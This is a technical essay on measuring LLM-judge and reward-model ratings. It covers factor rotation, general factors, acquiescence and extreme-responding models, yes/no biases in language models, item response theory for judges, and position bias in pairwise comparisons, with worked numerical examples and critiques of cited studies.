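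The exact loadings are less trustworthy than their three decimal places imply. Five criteria have only ten correlations among them, but a three-factor model has twelve unknowns (fifteen loadings, minus three for the free choice of rotation). A model with more unknowns than data can reproduce nearly any set of correlations, so its good fit is no evidence for three factors. The communality of 0.995 for correctness is also suspicious, because it leaves only 0.5% of the variance in those scores for noise, and a language model's ratings on a five-point scale are surely noisier than that.

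### How varimax can hide a general factor

Varimax also has a built-in preference against a general factor, meaning one underlying variable that accounts for much of the correlation among all the ratings. Imagine four criteria. Two of them, clarity and style, concern the prose. The other two, relevance and following instructions, concern fit to the question. Correlations are 0.58 within each pair and 0.40 between the pairs. Here are two sets of loadings that give exactly these correlations:

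| Criterion | Unrotated 1 | Unrotated 2 | Varimax 1 | Varimax 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Style | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Relevance | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Following instructions | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

In the unrotated solution, every criterion depends mostly on one general factor, and a weaker second factor contrasts prose with fit. Varimax changes this solution because it maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, and here those squared loadings are all equal. The rotated solution seems to show a valence factor and an appropriateness factor that are uncorrelated. A reader who saw only the last two columns could easily conclude that the raters had judged the two qualities independently, although every pair of criteria correlates at 0.40 or more.

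Varimax also divided a general factor between two columns of the Arena-Hard table. If we rotate the axes so that the first factor covers as much variance as possible, its loadings become 0.96 for completeness, 0.93 for correctness, 0.92 for style, −0.24 for conciseness and 0.17 for safety. Its share of all the variance rises from 41% to 54%, and its share of the variance covered by the three factors together rises from 63% to 85%. Much of what the published table lists under Accuracy is therefore this general factor. A smaller difference remains between correctness on the one hand and completeness and style on the other.

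A bifactor model tests for a general factor directly. Each criterion loads on the general factor and on at most one group factor, and all the factors are kept uncorrelated. In the example with four criteria, a general loading of 0.63 and a group loading of 0.42 for every criterion give the right correlations, which are 0.40 (0.63²) between criteria in different groups and 0.58 (0.63² + 0.42²) between criteria in the same group. The general factor then accounts for 67% of the variance in the total score (the sum of the four ratings), the two group factors for 15%, and noise for 18%. A researcher would compare the fit of this model with that of a model that has only the group factors.

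A bifactor test needs more criteria than Arena-Hard has. Estimating a group factor's loadings usually takes at least three criteria, so two groups would need six or more. Bifactor models are flexible enough to fit data well even when a different structure generated it, so a good fit alone isn't enough evidence of a bifactor structure.

### A shared factor can still depend on the question

Suppose a better study found a large general factor beyond doubt. It would be tempting to call it valence, since it raises every rating at once. But nothing in the analysis shows that the factor is independent of the question. Using the answer effect $a_j$ and the match effect $m_{ij}$ from the crossed table, we can write the score of answer $j$ on criterion $c$ as

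$$X_{jc} = \lambda_c\,(a_j + m_{ij}) + e_{jc}$$

In ordinary data, answer $j$ appears only under its own prompt $i$, so the factor analysis recovers the sum $a_j + m_{ij}$, a single number for each answer. The factor is pure valence if the match effects $m_{ij}$ are all zero and pure appropriateness if the answer effects $a_j$ are all zero, but the correlations and loadings can be identical in both cases. For example, an evaluator that marks a vaccine paragraph down for correctness, completeness and style because the prompt asked for a sorting function would produce a strong general factor that reflects appropriateness.

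Arena-Hard's criteria combine judgments of the answer itself with judgments of its fit to the prompt. In the judge's instructions, correctness includes following all instructions in the prompt, completeness depends on the audience the prompt specifies, and the friendly tone required under style applies "unless otherwise specified". The wording of the criteria might have helped if some had concerned only the answer and others only its fit.

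Feuer and colleagues have two results that bear more directly on the question. In one, they replaced the benchmark's questions with ones from non-technical internet forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They infer that judge scores are largely independent of the subject of the question. But the models wrote new answers to the new questions, so a model that answers most questions better than another would keep its rank even if the judge scored only how well each answer fit its question.

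In the other experiment, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed the top-scoring model's answers. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96%, compressing the answers cut it by 63%, changing one salient fact in each answer cut it by 13%, and repetitive wording cut it by 8%. Tone clearly affected the scores given by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, even when the question and factual claims stayed the same. The results are weaker evidence that tone mattered more than factual accuracy, because the sarcasm ran through nearly every line, while the factual change in the published example only adds "not" to one bullet point and adjusts a word to match.

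### Criteria that collapse into one

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, went back to Arena-Hard-Auto with four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Each judge scored the same five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers asked how well the criterion scores predict the verdict. They fitted a weighted sum of the five scores, and then a version that also includes their squares and products, and took whichever explained more. The rest is unexplained variance, and it was large:

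| Judge | Unexplained variance in the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

The paper gives the average as roughly 55%, but the eight judge set-ups in its chart average 61.5%. The paper probably included the chart's ninth entry, a leaderboard ranking with 0% unexplained, which lowers the mean to 55%.

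Unexplained variance could come from a judge ignoring its own criteria, but it also has other sources. When the researchers' program couldn't extract a score from a judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for about 13% and 17% of DeepSeek's scores in two of the set-ups without reasoning, and for a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores. The instructions also told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. A judge might go entirely by correctness on coding questions and entirely by style on poems, with equal numbers of each. If correctness and style were uncorrelated, a formula with fixed weights would leave half the variance unexplained, even though the judge had followed its instructions. That half would be sensitivity to the question, which is a kind of appropriateness. The effect is smaller when the criteria agree, because the weights then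 matter less. With a correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style, the same judge would leave 3.5% unexplained.

Correlations of that size are the paper's other main finding. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93 when averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that supposedly distinct criteria behave interchangeably. They measure it in two ways:

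- The cross-loading ratio divides a criterion's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other. In the 2024 table, correctness loads 0.574 on Accuracy and 0.809 on Quality, so if Accuracy is its own factor, the ratio is 0.71. The paper treats 1.5 as the borderline.
- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them. If style scores on different questions correlate at 0.50 on average, completeness scores do too, and style on one question correlates at 0.48 with completeness on another, the ratio is 0.96. At 1, knowing which criterion a score belongs to tells us nothing.

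They average these with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of items, here questions, ranks whatever is being tested. Alpha is high if the models that score well on some questions also score well on the rest.

All of these measures depend on which models are included. One of the sets included both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and any sensible judge would produce high correlations on models so unequal. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this objection to the study's use of alpha, because the level of alpha that the study credits to the judge depends partly on the samples scored. The paper argues that learning about the judge itself requires correct labels to compare it with, or several wordings of its instructions.

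Averaging also hides differences between the criteria. In the 2024 study, safety was nearly unrelated to the other criteria in single judgments. But when Feuer and colleagues compared models' average scores, using a panel of four judges, safety correlated at 0.73 with the overall score and style at 0.999. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them, and with it most of the evidence about fit, leaving a general difference between strong and weak models. The same thing happens in the 2025 study, where the criteria explain 99.8% of the differences in overall score after a leaderboard formula turns verdicts into rankings.

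Scoring all the criteria in a single reply may let a judge's good impression on the first spill over to the next, but this can't fully explain why the criteria agree. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness or style alone, the raw scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. High correlations between criteria also aren't evidence of halo on their own. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essay scores, because writers who do well on one trait tend to do well on others.

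### Other ratings, other factors

A general factor can appear without a judge. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 language models in six domains of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance, with loadings between 0.87 and 0.94. Some tasks were scored by formulas and others by language-model judges, and each group produced a single factor on its own. Each row of the analysis is a model, so the factor describes which models answer well. It shows how much agreement between scores we should expect before attributing any of it to the judge, but it can't show whether a judge generally prefers certain answers.

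Ratings of single answers look less uniform. In *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024), people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Here is how the other four correlate with helpfulness:

| Criterion | *HelpSteer* | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In *HelpSteer2*, the newer dataset, helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same rating. Coherence, which a reader can mostly judge without seeing the question, is much less closely tied to helpfulness. This is weak evidence that raters reward more than good prose. But these correlations also depend on the answers being rated. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the older dataset to 0.50 in *HelpSteer2*, which used stronger models whose answers were mostly coherent. The average coherence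 rating rose from 3.30 to 3.64 and its standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65, which left less variation to correlate with helpfulness. The correlation could therefore have fallen even if raters cared just as much about coherence.

The extra ratings also seem to add little when predicting which answer people prefer. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five HelpSteer2 criteria and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the five-criteria model picked the better answer 92.4% of the time and the helpfulness-only model 93.0%.

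*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model ratings of feedback that language models had written on computer science assignments. Human experts rated 200 pieces of feedback on 16 criteria, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on expert ratings scored 2,000. Several criteria correlated with one another in the human ratings, while most pairs had correlations near zero in the model's. In factor analyses with five factors and varimax rotation, misreading the student's work and getting facts wrong shared a factor for both the experts and the model, as did an encouraging tone and pointing out strengths. Comments on how to work and how to monitor one's own learning shared a factor with other teaching criteria in the human ratings, but hardly loaded on any factor in the model's.

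Qian and colleagues conclude that people judged feedback holistically and the model applied the rubric more mechanically. They may be right, but the two sets of ratings cover different feedback, and the model's scores had little room to vary. Its average content-quality scores ranged from 91 to 99 out of 100, depending on which model wrote the feedback. If nearly all feedback gets full marks for both specificity and tone, the two scores can't correlate much, whether the reviewer judges holistically or mechanically. The same problem affects the criteria closest to valence and appropriateness. Alignment with the assignment's goals correlated reasonably well with the other content ratings, but clarity correlated with them at only 0.10, which Qian and colleagues attribute to nearly all the feedback being fluent.

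The usual criteria may not capture how well an answer suits a particular person. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), people chose the answer that better suited a described user, and a reward model then estimated the five HelpSteer2 qualities of each answer. None of the five correlated much with being chosen. However, the researchers pooled answers from all the prompts, and the reward model's scores also vary with the prompt, which would weaken any real correlation.

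### Components inside reward models

Researchers have also looked for separate qualities in the internal representations from which reward models compute their scores.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, started from about 550,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, they fed the prompt and the preferred answer into a model, did the same with the rejected answer, and subtracted one representation from the other. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, this method does not separate out noise. Each direction can serve as its own reward model, which scores an answer by how far its representation lies along that direction.

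The first component did about as well as a score trained on the same data. Using representations from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, it picked the better answer in 86.9% of RewardBench comparisons, compared with 86.2% for the trained score. On a second test, which covers preferences that depend on context, it reached 83.9%, compared with 85.3%. It was also the best of the top 100 components for ordinary chat, safety and reasoning. Of all the components in these studies, it has the strongest evidence of working across topics.

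Later components were more specialised. With a smaller reward model of 2 billion parameters, the tenth component reached 96% on humour and 80% on user-friendliness, compared with 69% and 51% for the trained score. Some of this is luck, since Luo and colleagues report the best of 100 components on categories with as few as about 80 examples. The best of 100 random directions would reach around 65% on a category that small, so the larger figures are probably real. The useful components also varied by task, with chat relying mainly on the first few and safety drawing more evenly on many.

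The first component may just be the original reward, including any part of it that depends on the question, which is a simpler explanation than valence, though valence is a natural candidate. The representations came from models already trained to score answers, and that training would have separated good and bad answers along whatever direction the score uses. The models processed each answer together with its own prompt, and Luo and colleagues did not check whether an answer keeps its position along the component under a different prompt. "Holds across topics" therefore means here that the component is useful for many kinds of question, which could be because it tracks how well an answer fits its question.

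#### Reading off known qualities

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for six qualities chosen in advance: harmlessness and the five from HelpSteer. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a human label such as "correct" or "incorrect" from the model's representation. No reward model ranked high on all six. UltraRM-13B, for example, reached 74.5% on helpfulness but 54.5% on harmlessness, while another model reached 90.9% on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness.

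A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the score uses it. Some of the successes may not show even that. Probes on several unrelated reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if they always predicted the more common label. Because human ratings of helpfulness and correctness are highly correlated, probes for the two could be using nearly the same direction.

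Huo and colleagues also grouped the representations of labelled answers into clusters and measured how far new prompt-and-answer pairs lay from the clusters' centres. An exchange about making a pipe bomb lay close to the harmlessness clusters. Other pairs were far from the clusters for all six qualities, which the researchers take as a sign that the reward depends on something else or that the case is hard. When they left such pairs out of training, the resulting language model beat a reference model 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% with no pairs left out and 54.3% when they dropped the same number at random. The distances are evidently informative, but they may reflect the prompt rather than the answer, since a question about pipe bombs might land near the harmlessness clusters whatever the reply. None of the six probes was tested by changing the prompt while keeping the answer the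 same.

#### Differences between people

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, looked for components in the disagreements among users. They assumed that each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that everyone shares:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x, y)$$

Here $\phi^j$ is the $j$-th base reward and $\lambda_i^j$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it. On a dataset with 1,500 users, using more than about six base rewards did little to improve predictions of choices. The tests used people and prompts that the model had not trained on, so the base rewards still help to predict who will choose what on new prompts.

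Most of the choices came from language models playing the part of users. In one dataset, each simulated user had two assigned traits, such as a liking for short answers, and the analysis recovered components that GPT-4 labelled "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". This suggests the method can find traits that were built into the data, but it doesn't tell us what real users' preferences consist of. In a more realistic study with 28 volunteers, answers tailored to each person based on 15 choices beat GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time.

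The base rewards have the same ambiguity as factor loadings, because we can mix them in any reversible way and adjust the users' weights to compensate without changing any prediction. Six base rewards therefore don't amount to six natural kinds of preference. This approach would also be poor at separating valence from appropriateness, because it relies on differences between users, and nearly everyone wants both a clear answer and an answer to the question they asked.

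#### Reasons in words

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) worked with descriptions instead of numbers. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and had GPT-4o suggest why the person preferred the winner. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. They merged similar ones and dropped categories that applied to less than 1% of the data, which left 21 categories covering more than 89% of the reasons. The title uses "basis" loosely, since the categories overlap and most choices have two of them.

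The categories remained valid within topics. Fifty human raters saw the same pairs of answers and picked reasons from the suggested category more often than random reasons from the same topic. But how often each category applied depended on the topic. For example, humour was common in arts and humanities questions and almost absent in computer science questions.

This is the only one of these analyses with a category explicitly about fit, which is relevance. Relevance applied to 15% of the choices, compared with 48% for clarity and 39% for thoroughness. GPT-4o can evidently describe fit separately from other reasons, but it already knew which answer the voter had chosen, and a plausible explanation may not be the voter's actual reason. The 15% figure also doesn't measure how much people care about relevance, because relevance can't decide the vote when both answers are relevant.

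## Acquiescence and extreme responding in people and language models

A general factor can also come from the raters. Suppose fifty people each score a different batch of answers for clarity and relevance, and some of them like giving high marks. Those people give high marks for both, so clarity and relevance correlate in the pooled ratings even if they are unrelated in the answers. (If one person had scored every answer, the same liking would have raised all the marks equally and left the correlation unchanged.)

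Psychologists have studied response styles for decades, mostly in self-report questionnaires. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, treat a response style as a tendency to prefer certain answer categories whatever the item is about. Acquiescence is a preference for agreeing, extreme responding a preference for the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding a preference for the middle.

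### A statement and its reverse

Suppose raters see the statement "This answer is clear" and respond from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A 4 may mean that the rater finds the answer clear, or that the rater agrees with most statements. To tell which, we can add a statement that means the opposite, such as "This answer is hard to follow".

| Rater | "Clear" | "Hard to follow" | Half the difference | Average minus 3 |
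|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Ana and Ben give the same response to the first statement, but Ben agrees both that the answer is clear and that it is hard to follow, which reflects his tendency to agree more than the answer's clarity. Half the difference between the two responses measures the opinion, and the distance of their average from the midpoint measures acquiescence. Cleo may find the answer clearer than Ana does, or may just be lenient. We can't tell which from the reversed statement, because a lenient rater favours the answer on both statements.

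Reversed statements also help show whether a correlation between two criteria comes from acquiescence or from the answers being rated. Suppose clarity and relevance are unrelated, but differences in acquiescence account for 20% of the variance in each rating. Ratings of "This answer is clear" and "This answer is relevant" then correlate at 0.20. If we replace the second statement with "This answer is off the point", acquiescence still raises both ratings, so the correlation stays at 0.20. It becomes −0.20 when we flip the reversed ratings so that high numbers are good again. A positive correlation that came from the answers would still be positive after the flip.

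With many items, researchers can estimate acquiescence as a factor of its own. Billiet and McClendon published a model of this kind in 2000, and Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman developed it further in *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006). Write $y_{ik}$ for person $k$'s response to item $i$:

$$y_{ik} = \mu_i + \lambda_i f_k + z_k + e_{ik}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average response to the item, $f_k$ is the person's level of the trait, and $e_{ik}$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ is positive for items worded in one direction and negative for reversed items. Acquiescence, $z_k$, has a loading of 1 on every item, whichever way it is worded. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out $z_k$, which assumes everyone has the same baseline.

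The equal loadings keep real content out of the acquiescence factor. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European attitudes to family and gender roles, gives this as a reason for fixing them, since a factor with free loadings might capture "some obscure 'content'". In ratings of answers, valence would load positively on "clear" and negatively on "hard to follow", so it could not be mistaken for acquiescence, which raises both. If every statement is favourable, however, valence and acquiescence produce the same pattern. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* warns that the method only makes sense with reversed items. Researchers can't use it on datasets such as HelpSteer2, where raters score how helpful, correct and coherent an answer is but there are no reversed items.

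*Random intercept EFA of personality scales* (Aichholzer, 2014) applied the model to two German questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Acquiescence explained only 2.8% of the variance in one and 7.5% in the other, but allowing for it still separated the traits more clearly. On a measure where 1 means that every item loads only on its own trait, the first questionnaire rose from 0.78 to 0.84 and the second from 0.73 to 0.90. Interviewers gave the first face to face, while people filled in the second themselves, so the difference between the two may not be due to their items.

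Detecting acquiescence doesn't always make it possible to recover a person's opinion. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ten items, half of them reversed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Someone with a low level of the trait averages 1.4 on the ordinary items and 3.6 on the reversed ones. If that person turns every "disagree" into an "agree", the averages become 3.4 and 3.6. The overall average is now 3.5, one point above the midpoint, which reveals the acquiescence. But subtracting a point from every response leaves averages of 2.4 and 2.6, which look like those of someone with almost no opinion. The correction fails because the model assumes acquiescence is added to an opinion, when here it has replaced the opinion.

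In simulations by Nieto and colleagues, the model with an acquiescence factor fitted the data very well but estimated people's true trait levels no better than a model that ignored acquiescence. They also point out that carelessness can look much like acquiescence. If the person in the example had read the reversed items as ordinary ones, the total score would have been 25, compared with 24 for acquiescence and 14 for honest, careful answers.

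### Splitting a rating into direction and strength

Reversed items don't reveal extreme responding, because someone who strongly agrees with one statement and strongly disagrees with its opposite is perfectly consistent. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, credit Böckenholt with a different approach, the response tree, which treats a rating as a series of smaller decisions. Debelak (2024), in *Investigating heterogeneity in IRTree models for multiple response processes*, describes one for a scale from 0 to 5:

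1. The rater either disagrees (0, 1 or 2) or agrees (3, 4 or 5).
2. The rater then chooses either the moderate category on that side (2 or 3) or a stronger one.
3. A rater who wants a stronger category chooses either the end of the scale (0 or 5) or the category next to it (1 or 4).

The probability of a rating is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose two raters each have an 80% chance of agreeing that an answer is clear. When the mild rater agrees, they go beyond the moderate category 50% of the time, and when they do, they choose the end of the scale 40% of the time. For the emphatic rater, these figures are 90% and 80%. The mild rater's chance of giving a 5 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%, and the emphatic rater's is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 57.6%.

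| Rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4% | 6% | 10% | 40% | 24% | 16% | 3.22 |
| Emphatic | 14.4% | 3.6% | 2% | 8% | 14.4% | 57.6% | 3.77 |

The emphatic rater's average is half a point higher, even though both raters are equally likely to find the answer clear. If each had only a 20% chance of finding an answer clear, the mild rater would average 1.78 and the emphatic one 1.23. So when most answers are good, extreme responding looks like leniency and raises the ratings on every criterion together. This could happen with the coherence ratings in HelpSteer2, which are mostly near the top of the scale.

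An extreme rating can express a strong opinion. We can call it a habit only if the same person chooses the ends of the scale on largely unrelated items. Henninger and Plieninger cite evidence that response styles carry over between unrelated traits.

### Responding to how good an item sounds

People also respond to how desirable an item sounds. *Social desirability in personality inventories* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2013) illustrates this with two imaginary people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, who are equally extraverted. Jill rates herself on her behaviour alone, while Jack also considers how popular each item sounds, so he rates himself higher than Jill on flattering items and the same on neutral ones. Reversed items wouldn't reveal this bias, because he would agree that he is friendly and disagree that he is cold.

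Dean Peabody worked out a way to separate the two influences in 1967. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, explain it with four words:

| | Restrained | Daring |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Cautious | Bold |
| Unfavourable | Timid | Rash |

A typical personality scale would contrast cautious with rash, or bold with timid, and so mix description with approval. With all four words, we can measure each separately. Say someone rates a friend 5 for bold, 3 for cautious, 3 for rash and 1 for timid. The favourable words average 4 and the unfavourable ones 2, a difference of two points for approval. The daring words also average 4 and the restrained ones 2, a difference of two points for daring. The average of all four is 3, the midpoint, so there is no sign of acquiescence.

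Researchers could do the same with answers from a language model. Using "concise", "thorough", "curt" and "long-winded" would separate a rater's view of an answer's length from approval of the answer. It is harder to find an unflattering word for the same quality as "accurate" or "relevant". Peabody had this problem with personality too. In the 1967 study he left out adjectives he couldn't pair, including those about achievement and affiliation, and he added these only in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984).

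Evaluation strongly affects how people answer personality questionnaires. The Big Five traits should be unrelated in theory, but people's scores on them correlate. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, found in three questionnaires that a single general factor, related to social desirability, accounted for almost all the variance the five traits shared. Rewording the items made them much less desirable without changing the five-factor structure. People who scored high on social desirability changed their answers considerably more than those who scored low, who answered the old and new items in much the same way.

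In the 2013 study, Bäckström and Björklund had psychology students reword the items, with fifteen minutes for every ten. The instructions gave the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others". When 127 people answered both versions, the first principal component explained 19.8% of the variance in the neutral version, compared with 27.8% in the original. The average correlation between traits fell from 0.27 to 0.09. The neutral scales were also less reliable, which by itself lowers correlations, but a rough correction for this still leaves a drop from about 0.3 to about 0.1. A bigger worry is that the rewording may have changed some of the content along with the tone. Needing to help others may not be the same trait as loving to, and the neutral scales correlated with the originals at between 0.60 and 0.84.

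Ratings by other people suggest that the general factor largely reflects the person doing the rating. In a follow-up study, Bäckström and Björklund (2014) found an evaluative factor in self-ratings and another in ratings by peers, but the two did not correlate. If the factor reflected a generally admirable character, peers should have noticed it, and the two should have correlated. Bäckström also reports that people who rate themselves high on the factor tend to rate others high on it too.

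Evaluation should stay in ratings of answers, because the rater's task is to say how good an answer is. Neutral wording could remove valence and appropriateness along with the response habit. Approval does get in the way when a personality researcher wants to know whether someone is talkative, but even in personality research, Saucier and colleagues warn that removing desirability "removes important substance, not just style".

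### Yes and no in language models

Some language models describe themselves in flattering terms when they answer questionnaires. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 items about their behaviour, such as whether they refuse too much or add disclaimers. The largest of the five factors was a broad "good assistant" factor. Contreras suggests that it comes from a trained habit of presenting oneself as helpful. Simple agreement is a less likely cause because about half of the direct statements were reversed. Across the five factors, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour.

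Yes-or-no questions give a more direct test of acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 37,975 variants of questions about legal texts. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral questions, but said "yes" to only 1,249 of the plain yes-or-no versions. Across the five models, switching from the neutral to the plain yes-or-no wording increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. People, by contrast, lean towards "yes", by about 10% according to an estimate that Braun cites.

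Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" even when it means agreement, but the counts fit a simpler explanation, that the models became less willing to endorse the proposition however they had to express it. The crucial test is the "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" questions, where "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o answered "no" to 1,476 of them. Braun counts this as an increase over the 1,265 times GPT-4o chose the second option, "Void" or its equivalent, in the neutral version. But "no" here matches the first option, which GPT-4o chose 2,129 times, so on that comparison "no" became rarer. The same is true of the other four models. The neutral questions may also have inflated the first option by listing it first.

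In a larger comparison, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others strongly favoured "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? The correct answer is "yes", but it becomes "no" if the question asks whether the statement is false.

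Hasan and colleagues score each model by its competence floor, the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. A model that always says "yes" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its floor is 0 even if most of the questions call for a "yes". Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above chance. Negation caused some of the errors, since changing how a question expressed the same negation moved accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. But the test also included questions without negation, some calling for a "yes" and others for a "no", so confusion over negation can't be the whole explanation.

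The same habit could affect models that judge answers using a checklist, though these tests did not have models judge answers. A judge that favours "yes" would pass too many answers on "Does this answer address the question?" and look insensitive to appropriateness. Also asking "Does this answer miss the question?" would show whether the bias towards "yes" was the reason.

### How judges use a rating scale

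With longer scales, judges can differ in which marks they use. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, model this with item response theory, which test designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. In their version, the probability that answer $j$ gets a mark of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_j \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta_j - \beta_k)}}$$

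where $\theta_j$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_k$ is the threshold for the mark, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes between levels of quality. An answer exactly at a threshold has a 50% chance of reaching that mark.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and an answer has a quality of 1. Two judges both have a threshold of 0.5 for a 4, so each has a 73% chance of giving at least a 4. If one judge's threshold for a 5 is 2 and the other's is 1, their chances of giving a 5 are 12% and 50%. An extreme responder has outer thresholds close to the middle, while a lenient judge has thresholds that are all lower by the same amount. Statistical models of human raters make similar distinctions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) proposes a model with separate terms for a rater's severity, thresholds and sharpness.

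Choi and colleagues describe a case where one judge uses all five marks and another uses only 3, 4 and 5. The second judge's data don't show where its lower thresholds are, so comparing the two judges' thresholds directly would be misleading. Choi and colleagues instead compare the estimated quality of the answers. For each judge, they calculate the difference in typical quality between the answers with its highest mark and those with its lowest, then divide it by the same difference for human raters. A ratio above 1 means the judge's top and bottom marks are further apart in quality than people's. The range of marks alone is poor evidence of a habit, since a judge may avoid 1 and 2 because none of the answers is that bad.

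Choi and colleagues overstate what $\theta_j$ measures by calling it the "latent genuine quality" of an answer. To check a judge's consistency, they estimate $\theta_j$ from the judge's marks under several versions of its instructions that differ only in typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. This removes effects of the wording. But if the judge prefers long answers under every version, that preference becomes part of $\theta_j$.

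### What remains in pairwise choices

Many habits disappear when an evaluator compares answers. Suppose rater $k$ gives answer $j$ the mark

$$X_{jk} = c_k + b_k q_j$$

where $q_j$ is how good the rater finds the answer as a reply to the prompt, $c_k$ is a constant for leniency or acquiescence, and $b_k$ is a positive number that is larger for raters who spread their marks out. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference is

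$$X_{1k} - X_{2k} = b_k(q_1 - q_2)$$

The constant no longer appears, and the spread $b_k$ changes the size of the preference but not its direction. If $b_k$ rises from 1 to 2, a gap of 1 becomes 2 and the Bradley–Terry probability rises from 73% to 88%, but the same answer is still preferred. On a real 5-point scale, an emphatic rater might give both answers a 5, which would hide the difference but not reverse it. When a dataset records only the winner, $b_k$ doesn't matter either, but it does matter if raters also record how strongly they prefer the winner.

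A rater's constant leniency or strictness cancels only if the same rater marked both answers. If a lenient rater marked one and a strict rater the other, the difference in their leniency becomes part of the apparent preference. The effect of desirability cancels only in part. A flattering criterion such as "helpful" may lead a rater like Jack to raise both answers' marks equally, and this increase cancels. But if the rater gives one answer a higher mark because it sounds more admirable, the extra credit remains in the difference between the marks.

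In comparisons, judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). This position bias takes the place of acquiescence, and swapping the order works like reversing a statement. Suppose the log odds of choosing answer A are 0.5 on its merits, and that coming first adds 1 to an answer's log odds while coming second subtracts 1. The judge then chooses A 82% of the time when A is first and 38% of the time when it is second. Averaging the log odds, 1.5 and −0.5, recovers the 0.5. If developers instead shuffle the order and pool the choices, neither position has an advantage, but the bias still makes the preference look weaker than it is, because A wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of only 0.4.

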